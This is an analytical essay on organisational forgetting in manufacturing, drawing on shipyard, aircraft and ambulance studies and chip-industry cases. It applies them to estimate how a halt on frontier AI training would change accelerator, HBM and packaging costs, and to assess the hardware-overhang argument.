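Wright's law has no term for lost knowledge, so it never predicts that unit cost will rise, even if a factory closes for ten years and all its engineers leave. Economists who doubt this replace cumulative volume with a stock of experience that shrinks unless new production replenishes it, and they call the shrinkage organisational forgetting.

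### A stock of experience that shrinks

The usual model has two equations:

E(t) = d × E(t-1) + q(t-1)

C(t) = C1 × E(t)^(-b)

Here E(t) is the factory's experience at the start of month t, measured in units of output; q(t-1) is its output in the previous month; and d is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If d is 1, E is cumulative volume and the model is Wright's law. If d is 0.96, the factory loses 4% of its experience every month.

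Experience stays constant when new production exactly replaces the loss, which happens at E = q / (1-d). A factory that makes 10,000 units a month and retains 96% therefore levels off at the equivalent of 250,000 units, however many it has made in total. Suppose it has already made a million units at that rate, which brings it very close to this level, and then cuts output to 2,000 a month. At a learning rate of 20%, the two models diverge:

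| Months after the cut | Experience | Unit cost with forgetting | Unit cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 173,000 | 113 | 99 |
| 24 | 125,000 | 125 | 99 |
| 60 | 67,000 | 153 | 96 |
| Eventually | 50,000 | 168 | Still falling slowly |

If a factory's costs have levelled off, the long-run rise in cost after a cut in output does not depend on how fast experience is lost. Experience eventually falls in proportion to output, so a fivefold cut multiplies unit cost by 5^b, or 1.68, for any d below 1. Slower loss only delays the rise. A cut may not raise cost if the product is new. A factory with the equivalent of only 40,000 units of experience would lose 1,600 a month, so making 2,000 a month would still lower its costs.

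Rapid loss of experience is hard to tell apart from economies of scale. If a factory loses 25% of its experience each month, more than two-thirds of its stock of experience, E, comes from the last four months when output is steady, so E is little more than a measure of recent output. If unit cost rises after a production cut, the workers may have lost skill, or the factory may be spreading the same rent and supervision over fewer units.

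### How fast shipyards and aircraft plants forgot

The first influential estimates of this loss came from the wartime shipyards that built Liberty ships. Many yards built the same design, and their output changed quickly. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly and that cumulative output significantly overstates how long it lasts. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, quotes a summary by César Hidalgo that puts their estimate of the rate of loss at 15 to 25% a month.

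In a 2000 study of the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner, Lanier Benkard found that forgetting was slower but still substantial. Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, and the labour needed per aircraft rose even though the total number built was still growing. Benkard estimated that about 96% of experience survived each month, or 61% each year.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the shipyards using data from primary sources in the US National Archives. The new estimates of the rate of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts them at 3 to 6% a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6%, but at 3% it would take almost two years.

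The table shows what each rate would mean for a factory that stopped production for a year and then restarted, again at a learning rate of 20%:

| Monthly loss | Basis | Experience left after a year | Rise in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Argote and colleagues, upper figure | 3% | 204% |
| 15% | Argote and colleagues, lower figure | 14% | 87% |
| 6% | Thompson, upper figure | 48% | 27% |
| 4% | Benkard | 61% | 17% |
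| 3% | Thompson, lower figure | 69% | 12% |
| 0% | Thompson, if there was no forgetting | 100% | 0% |

These increases could be too small, because adding forgetting to a model usually raises the estimated learning rate. Experience then doubles fewer times, which is also why adding carry-over between generations raises the estimate.

Part of the difference between the shipyard estimates probably comes from what the yards were building. Thompson's records made it possible to control for the mix of products. Without that control, a yard that was moving its workers to another type of vessel could appear to be losing its knowledge of how to build Liberty ships. Thompson had also shown earlier that new equipment accounted for much of the yards' apparent learning. Cranes and welding machines remain useful after six months of lower output, so the share of the improvement that came from equipment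 would not have been lost through forgetting.

Ford's M-20 armoured car kept getting quicker to build after Ford cut production, which is another reason to doubt the highest rates of knowledge loss. If 25% of accumulated experience were lost each month, even a steady output of 400 cars a month would maintain experience equal to only 1,600 cars, and a deep cut should have raised the labour per car within months.

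Economists have challenged the aircraft result too. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski on the L-1011 and the McDonnell Douglas MD-80. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the MD-80's costs as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. The three economists compared costs in the months before and after strikes, during which supervisors and managers kept production going without the assembly workers. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and then quickly returned to normal. The economists attribute this to individual workers getting out of practice.

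The strikes are a better test of the shipyard rate than of Benkard's. At the shipyard rate of 25% a month, a two-month interruption would erase 44% of a factory's experience and raise unit cost by 20%, which would be hard to miss. At Benkard's rate of 4% a month, it would erase 8% and raise cost by less than 3%, so a slight increase is about what would be expected. A strike during which managers keep working also shows little about the effects of several years of low output and layoffs.

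Their other argument is stronger. They built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance, since airlines with grounded aircraft may demand parts that have to be taken from unfinished planes. The model's estimates closely matched the MD-80's actual costs, including during a period when costs rose as McDonnell Douglas increased output to meet new orders. They had no data on shortages for the L-1011 and used a substitute, but the role of forgetting still shrank. If suppliers aren't ready when a factory increases output again, the factory can therefore become less efficient even if its workers have forgotten nothing.

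Thompson's lower figures and Benkard's estimate are more believable than the original shipyard rates. A knowledge loss of 0 to 4% a month is a reasonable range for a plant that depends on manual assembly. Losses in the upper half of that range matter if output stays low for years.

### People, records and machines

A single value of d does not show why knowledge was lost. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the loss that occurs when workers get out of practice from the loss that occurs when they leave and take their experience with them. They used records of ambulance trauma calls in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, which let them link performance to individual paramedics.

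In their model, λ is the share of a current employee's experience that remains useful from one period to the next, and γ is the share of a former employee's experience that the company retains. If new recruits contribute as much as established staff, turnover's share of all forgetting is:

turnover's share = (λ - γ) / (1 - γ)

One study found that turnover caused twice as much forgetting as skill decay. For example, if the experience of employees who stayed lost 2% of its value each month, the experience of those who left would lose 6%. After a year, 78% of a remaining employee's experience would still be useful, but only 48% of a former employee's.

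The rate at which a company loses manufacturing knowledge depends on what it does when orders fall, and is not a fixed property of its technology. Two factories could cut output by the same amount but lose knowledge at very different rates if one laid off its engineers and the other assigned them to improve yields.

An ambulance company is an extreme case because it has to send the nearest crew and cannot always match its best people to the hardest calls. David and Brachet say this makes it harder for the organisation to make up for individual losses. They also argue that failing to record experience worsens both kinds of forgetting, because current workers have no records to refresh their memories and new workers have none to learn from.

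A chip factory records far more of its manufacturing knowledge than a shipyard did. The bonding temperature for an HBM stack, for example, is stored in a machine's program, while a riveter's speed depended on practice. The factory also keeps measurements from earlier wafers, so engineers can check whether a restarted machine behaves as it did before. According to the research that David and Brachet review, skills fade most in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, and speed fades sooner than accuracy. In a chip factory, machines carry out most of the fixed sequences and set the pace. Engineers mainly diagnose failures, a skill that is harder to write down.

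Improvements can fade even in factories that deliberately try to record them. In *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, Anupam Agrawal and Suresh Muthulingam analysed 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. Forgetting affected 16% of the quality gains, according to the University of Illinois, where Agrawal taught. Agrawal says that improvements companies introduce at a supplier commonly degrade slowly afterwards. The study measured quality, which is closer to yield than the labour hours in the ship and aircraft studies. It suggests that recording a correct setting is not enough if nobody checks that the factory still follows it.

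### Chip lines that stopped, moved or shrank

No published study appears to have estimated d for a chip factory. The closest evidence comes from companies that had to copy or restart a production line, and from downturns in the memory market.

Copying a production line shows how much of its manufacturing knowledge a company can transfer. Hatch and Mowery found that matching equipment helps. Intel took this furthest with its Copy Exactly policy, which required a new factory to reproduce the original's machines, settings and procedures in detail and to get approval for any change. In October 2024, Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said that early yields at its Arizona factory were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan.

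TSMC's Arizona factory had almost no production experience, so nearly all of its know-how must have come from Taiwan. TSMC sent experienced engineers as well as recipes, and had trained many of its American recruits in Taiwan. The case shows that know-how can be transferred when the original factory is still running and its staff can help. A company that had closed its only line and dismissed the staff would have neither advantage.

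A fire in March 2021 stopped a production line at Renesas's Naka factory in Japan. The company resumed production in April and restored its earlier capacity by late June, although it had to replace damaged machines. At the rates of forgetting that Thompson or Benkard estimated, a month without production would have raised costs by no more than 2%, so the quick recovery is consistent with either slow forgetting or none. Yield would also be a better measure than capacity of whether the restarted line worked as well as before.

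The memory downturns lasted longer, but they don't separate the effect of forgetting from other causes either. In the downturn of 2008 and 2009, the German DRAM maker Qimonda became insolvent. It had built its memory cells in trenches etched into the silicon, while most of its rivals stacked them above the surface, so much of its experience was of little use to the surviving companies. Rhines's long curve of revenue per transistor shows no lasting break in those years, but it mostly reflects miniaturisation and could easily hide a temporary loss of skill at individual factories.

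In the downturn of 2022 and 2023, Micron cut wafer starts by close to 30% and planned to cut its workforce by about 15%. Its 2023 accounts included charges for underused factories, which raised the recorded cost of each chip. These charges came from spreading fixed costs over fewer wafers and would have appeared even if no manufacturing knowledge had been lost. In early 2024, Micron and SK Hynix both began volume production of HBM3E, which is harder to make than the memory they had been cutting back.

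The companies therefore made better HBM despite deep cuts in ordinary memory. But those cuts lasted only about a year, and demand for HBM was already growing, so the engineers most important to HBM probably stayed busy.

Chip makers may lose more knowledge by replacing their products than by slowing production. If only 18% of experience carries over to the next technology, as Goldberg and colleagues estimated for foundries, and each technology lasts two years, the loss equals forgetting about 7% a month. That is faster than any later estimate for ships or aircraft. Much of the detailed experience with a given accelerator would soon become obsolete anyway, so losing it would matter mainly if the manufacturer wanted to keep making the same product.

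### Which know-how in HBM and packaging is most exposed

No one has measured how much knowledge is lost in HBM stacking or advanced packaging when output falls, so any ranking of processes by knowledge loss has to be inferred from where the knowledge is kept and who else uses it.

Solutions built into a design are probably the least likely to be lost when output falls. The new mask that raised Blackwell's yield and the extra power vias in SK Hynix's HBM3E will still work after a year of low output. Recipes and machine settings should also last if the machines and materials stay the same.

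Knowledge is also fairly safe when other products use it. Most DRAM wafers do not go into HBM, so memory makers would keep gaining experience with DRAM even if HBM orders collapsed. TSMC's logic factories also serve phone and computer makers. By contrast, HBM stacking and CoWoS depend heavily on accelerators, and few other products would keep those teams in practice.

In stacking and packaging, the knowledge most at risk is probably how to find the cause of an unfamiliar failure. When a 12-layer stack warps, the fault may lie in the grinding, the moulding material, the bonding machine or an interaction between them. An engineer who has seen hundreds of failed stacks may recognise the pattern, but a record of the correct settings only helps with problems that someone has already solved. If David and Brachet's result applies even roughly, layoffs would damage this skill more than low output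 would if the engineers stayed.

Knowledge can also be lost at TSMC's suppliers, because TSMC develops new packages together with them. If a maker of substrates or bonding machines lost most of its orders, it might close a production line or change a material. TSMC's old recipe might then no longer give the same yield, and TSMC might have to relearn part of the process even if it had kept all its engineers.

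## What a halt would do to cost declines

A ban on training frontier models would not by itself stop any chip factory. It would change what accelerators cost to make only if manufacturers lost orders or needed permission to produce, and proposals differ on this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing the development of AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A forum post, *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, asks what would happen if GPU production itself dropped by 95% for a few years. For the makers of accelerators, a halt could mean any of the following:

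- an inference-only halt, in which companies stop training frontier models but keep buying accelerators for inference (running models they have already trained);
- a slump, in which purchases of accelerators level off or shrink;
- a production limit, in which governments restrict how many accelerators manufacturers may make.

Whether an inference-only halt would turn into a slump depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from training.

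### How much demand comes from training

The consultancy McKinsey estimates that inference accounted for 47% of AI data-centre capacity in 2025 and expects about 60% by 2030, according to 冀 (2026), in *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里*. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecasts $42 billion of spending on AI-optimised cloud infrastructure in 2026, with $23.3 billion for inference and $19 billion for training (Gliddon, 2026, in *Gartner*). That market is a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

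Frontier developers account for only some of the computing that does not go to inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing that the five largest developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) had at the end of 2025. Together they had the equivalent of 6.1 million Nvidia H100s, or 38% of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation worldwide. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and R&D, including training. If the other four did the same, frontier R&D took about a fifth of the world's AI computing. The true share could be a little higher, since Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

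A ban that covered only final training runs, the ones that produce released models, would remove much less computing. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. At those proportions, such a ban on the five largest developers would remove 2 to 4% of AI computing.

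Developers could also move their training chips to inference instead of buying new ones, so orders could drop by more than training's share of computing. The drop would probably be brief, because chips for inference have been scarce. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In China, daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, 冀 reports. Supply is growing quickly too. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as its raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

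However, demand for inference might not keep growing without new models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that AI progress and the promise of more bring in revenue and investment. If investors concluded during a halt that models would stop improving, they might also cut spending on data centres, causing a slump.

A later halt would probably remove more demand. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing that much faster than the world, their combined share of its computing would rise from 20% to 40% in two and a half years.

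### What lower output does to unit cost

If accelerator output has doubled every year for a long time, last year's output is half of all the accelerators ever made. Production has grown at close to that rate, since the HBM market and TSMC's CoWoS capacity both roughly doubled in 2025.

Set the total made so far to 1. If output keeps doubling, manufacturers add 1 in the next year and 2 in the year after, which brings the total to 4. If output stays at last year's level, they add 0.5 each year and reach 2. If they cut output by four fifths, they add 0.1 each year and reach 1.2. The table gives the fall in unit cost over those two years:

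| Output | Cumulative volume after two years | Fall at a 20% learning rate | Fall at a 10% learning rate | Fall at 10% plus a time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 4.0 | 36% | 19% | 36% |
| Stays at last year's level | 2.0 | 20% | 10% | 29% |
| Drops by four fifths | 1.2 | 6% | 3% | 23% |
| Stops | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The last column assumes that cost also falls by 11% a year for reasons unrelated to volume. At that rate, the total decline is 36% if output keeps doubling, so both accounts fit the same past data. Volume and time also each account for about half of the decline, as the wartime evidence suggests.

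If manufacturing volume accounts for all of the decline in unit cost, a two-year production halt leaves unit cost 56% higher than it would have been with continued growth. If volume accounts for half of the decline, the gap is 23%, and cost still falls during the halt. If output is cut by four fifths instead of halted, the gaps are 47% and 20%, respectively.

An inference-only halt would do much less. Suppose it removes a share s of all AI computing, nothing replaces it, and all other demand keeps doubling. After two years, companies need 4 × (1 - s) times as much computing as they had at the start. They use the former training chips first and then buy the rest, so cumulative volume also ends at 4 × (1 - s), if all chips are alike and none wear out. At a 20% learning rate:

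| What the halt removes | Share of AI computing | Fall in unit cost over two years | Unit cost compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of the five largest developers | 2–4% | 35–36% | About 1% higher |
| All R&D by the five largest developers | About 20% | 31% | 7% higher |
| All AI computing except inference | 53% | 18% | 28% higher |

In the last case, companies would buy no new chips in the first year, because the former training chips would cover the growth in inference. By the end of the second year, unit cost would be close to what it would have been with flat output. But a ban that broad would go far beyond the frontier. These figures also assume that inference would not expand to use the freed chips, and that assumption is unlikely to hold given the shortage of 2026.

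Comparing a halt with continued doubling may exaggerate how much of the decline in unit cost any halt would prevent. Epoch AI doubts that computing can keep growing at its recent pace, since investment is already close to 1% of world output and takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. If production would have levelled off anyway, unit cost would fall by 20% without a halt, rather than the 36% expected from continued doubling. With production cut by four fifths, it would fall by 6%.

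An experience curve, however, leaves out the cost of idle equipment. Suppose fixed costs, such as machines and buildings, make up a third of a factory's unit cost at full output. If output drops by four fifths and the factory keeps all its machines and buildings, the fixed cost per unit rises fivefold and unit cost rises by 133%. That is far more than any cost increase from lost learning in the table, and more than forgetting would add in two years at the more credible rates. Manufacturers could avoid much of the increase by closing lines or using them for other products, which would be much easier for some of the three main components than for others.

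### Memory, packaging and logic

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI assumes a longer gap between making the logic dies and shipping the finished chip, and finds shares of more than 90% for HBM and CoWoS and about 12% for logic.

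Some of the small remainder of HBM and CoWoS goes into accelerators from designers that Epoch AI does not track, and some is unused capacity, so not all of it goes to other industries. The four companies' share of HBM rose to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

The next table compares two years without any orders from the four designers with two years of flat output. It uses a 20% learning rate with no time trend. For HBM and CoWoS, last year's output is again half of the total made so far. For logic it is a third, because Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC's combined output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers grew by about half in 2025, more slowly than HBM or CoWoS output.

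| Component | The four designers' share in 2025 | Fall in cost with flat output | Fall in cost without their orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 90% | 20% | 3% |
| CoWoS | 87% | 20% | 4% |
| Advanced logic | 10% | 15% | 14% |

A halt would barely slow learning in logic manufacturing, because phone and computer makers would keep ordering wafers. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four accelerator designers combined. A machine that sheds particles ruins phone chips as well as accelerators, and engineers can trace the fault from defects in either. Fixing it would save more per accelerator than per phone chip, because the accelerator's die is larger.

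A halt would reduce TSMC's revenue by a larger share than its wafer count. In 2025 the four designers spent an estimated $7.0 billion on logic and $8.3 billion on CoWoS. TSMC's revenue from 3- and 5-nanometre wafers was about $64 billion, and all of its CoWoS work would have brought in $9 to $10 billion at the same prices. Accelerators therefore supplied about a fifth of its revenue from these products. Losing that much revenue could lead TSMC to spend less on research even if its factories stayed busy.

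In late 2025, memory was 63% of an accelerator's parts bill. At those proportions, the declines in the table would make the parts about 4% cheaper overall, compared with 18% at flat output. This calculation treats the price Nvidia pays for memory as the cost of making it, but it shows that logic is too small a part of the bill for phones alone to keep accelerator costs falling.

Better yields or cheaper processing in ordinary DRAM, which used about four fifths of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, would still lower the cost of the dies in an HBM stack. In the hypothetical stack described earlier, the DRAM dies make up 60% of the cost of each stack the factory starts. If they became 20% cheaper, the stack would become 12% cheaper even if bonding did not improve. The 3% in the table does not include this saving.

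Events in 2026 suggest that memory makers can also move wafer capacity between HBM and ordinary DRAM. According to South Korean reports that Chiang relayed in June, SK Hynix was shifting more capacity toward ordinary DRAM while slowing its conversion to HBM4. The reports are weak evidence, since SK Hynix may mostly have left lines unconverted, which is easier than converting them back. High prices for ordinary DRAM also gave it a reason to shift, and those prices might not last in a slump because AI data centres buy ordinary DRAM too.

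Switching from HBM to ordinary DRAM would spread the cost of DRAM equipment over more wafers and keep the equipment's operators in practice. It would not use the machines that etch vias or bond layers, since ordinary DRAM does not need those steps. TSMC's advanced packaging lines have even fewer other uses. Some server processors now use CoWoS, but not nearly enough to replace demand from accelerators.

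A halt that allowed only inference would spare memory makers most of this, because inference depends heavily on HBM. An H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters for a single user takes about 21 milliseconds per token to read the model from memory and only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, according to 冀. Serving many users at once spreads that reading over more tokens. Some inference can also use cheaper memory, and Nvidia has announced a chip for processing prompts that uses the kind found in gaming cards. Deloitte, a consultancy, still expects most AI computing in 2026 to run on expensive, cutting-edge chips.

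### Keeping one product in production for longer

Lower demand could reduce unit cost in one way. If designers stopped replacing their accelerators every year or two, manufacturers could keep improving the same product. For example, TSMC's mature CoWoS-S packaging process still had fewer failures in 2025 than the newer CoWoS-L.

The earlier example of carry-over between generations, with a learning rate of 20%, a million units a year and a first unit that costs 100, can be extended to longer product lives. The table gives the average cost of the units made in one year:

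| Product | No carry-over | Each old unit counts as 0.13 of a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced every year | 15.8 | 13.3 |
| In its third year | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| In its third year, at a fifth of the output | 13.6 | 12.6 |

A product in its third year costs roughly half as much to make as one that the manufacturer replaces every year. It is still slightly cheaper if the manufacturer makes only 200,000 a year. When little experience carries over from one product to the next, as Irwin and Klenow found for DRAM, frequent replacement can therefore raise unit cost as much as a deep cut in output. If all experience carried over, replacing a product would lose no learning, and only the cut in output would raise unit cost.

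Actual savings would be smaller for packaging. TSMC's largest CoWoS packages exceeded 98% yield in the year they entered mass production, so two more years could not raise that yield much. HBM yield has more room to improve. If the yield of finished stacks rose from 80% to 95% over a longer product life, the cost of a working stack would fall by 16%.

Keeping an old design would also mean giving up the performance of a new one. FP16 performance per chip has grown by 62% a year in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, or 2.6-fold in two years. At that rate, a two-year-old accelerator that cost half as much to make as its replacement would still cost more per operation.

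A halt may not lengthen product lives either. In an inference-only halt, Nvidia, Google and Amazon would still compete on the cost of running models, so they would have good reason to keep releasing new chips. A slump or a production limit seems more likely to slow new releases, because each design would sell fewer units and bring in less money to pay for the next.

### Falling prices and falling costs

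Fortune (2026) names excessive demand as the main reason for rising chip costs, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year. A slump in demand would end the shortage, and prices could then drop steeply without any improvement in manufacturing.

In a slump, an accelerator's price can fall while its unit cost rises. Suppose one costs $6,400 to make and sells for $35,000. Nvidia might halve the price to $17,500 while idle equipment raises the unit cost by 10% to $7,040.

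Price and cost are harder to separate along a supply chain, because what SK Hynix charges is part of Nvidia's unit cost. If HBM4 fell from the $36 a gigabyte reported for 2027 back to $17, an accelerator with 288 gigabytes would cost Nvidia almost $5,500 less to make, even if SK Hynix's own cost per stack stayed the same.

Under a production limit, prices would probably rise. Companies that still wanted accelerators for inference would have to compete for fewer of them, as buyers of Japanese DRAM did after 1986, and manufacturers could earn higher margins on much lower output.

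Price cuts caused by lost demand would disappear when demand returned, though savings from better yields would remain. If governments lifted a halt and developers all tried to buy accelerators at once, the shortage would come back, and it could be worse if manufacturers had closed production lines in the meantime.

### Hardware overhang

Some opponents of a pause in AI training argue that hardware would keep getting cheaper and more plentiful during it. Once the pause ended, developers could train far larger models, and AI capabilities would jump instead of growing steadily. This accumulated potential is called a hardware overhang, and the dispute over it accounts for much of the interest in how a halt would affect chip costs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the concern with a hypothetical five-year ban on AI progress, after which governments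 lift all restrictions.

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog stated the central premise that compute "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI". In support, some writers point out that Nvidia could release several new generations of chips during a pause of a few years, each on a better manufacturing process. Critics reply that Nvidia plans its research and factory orders around expected sales, so if its largest customers stopped growing, it would invest less and progress would slow.

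AI Impacts agrees with the critics. It argues that GPUs and Google's TPUs should improve more slowly under a pause, because AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs. It also looked for past cases of overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good ones. The closest was the land speed record, which almost stopped advancing in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. The record rose very quickly after 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it.

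Jet engines had improved in the meantime because air forces and airlines wanted them, and record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market. On the 2025 figures, advanced logic is in a similar position, because accelerators use only a tenth of it. HBM and CoWoS are not, because they have hardly any other customers. But if a halt still allowed inference, it would sustain demand for the accelerator as a whole, as airlines did for jet engines. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger for a slump than for a ban that allows inference.

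The lack of historical examples is also weaker evidence against overhang than it seems. Few technologies have stopped developing for outside reasons while their inputs kept improving, so a search could find no examples even if overhang usually followed such a stop.

AI Impacts also mentions nuclear power, whose construction costs fell in the 1960s and then rose sharply as safety rules tightened. Those rules applied to the power plants themselves, so the case is more relevant to a production limit than to a ban on training. *Cruxes for overhang* excludes policies like production limits from the argument, because raising the cost of compute does not leave developers with cheap hardware to exploit later. The post argues that even a cap on training would lead to a jump only if governments lifted the cap suddenly or developers evaded it.

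OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This objection challenges Altman's sincerity more than the argument itself, but large purchases before a pause would leave more hardware available after it, whatever happened to unit cost.

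The number of chips would matter more than their unit cost. If output stayed flat for two years under the assumptions used above, the number of accelerators in the world would double. Learning from that production would cut unit cost by 20%, so a given budget would buy at most 25% more new accelerators.

Better designs would also raise performance per dollar more than manufacturing experience would. FP16 performance per dollar has grown by about 41% a year, doubling every two years. If volume accounted for 10 to 25% of that growth, as seems most plausible for the past, losing its contribution entirely would reduce the two-year gain from 2-fold to between 1.7- and 1.9-fold. An overhang would build up even if manufacturers learned nothing from production during the pause.

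That conclusion depends on chip companies continuing their research. In the earlier table, the time trend lowers cost by 11% a year regardless of output. If lower revenue reduced that rate to 6%, the two-year cost decline with output cut by four fifths would shrink from 23% to 14%. The loss from weaker research would be about three times the direct saving from the remaining output. Fortune (2025), in a commentary on what would happen to chip makers if the AI boom ended, recommends that they share research with each other and with universities to lower development costs. This could allow some research to continue despite lower sales.
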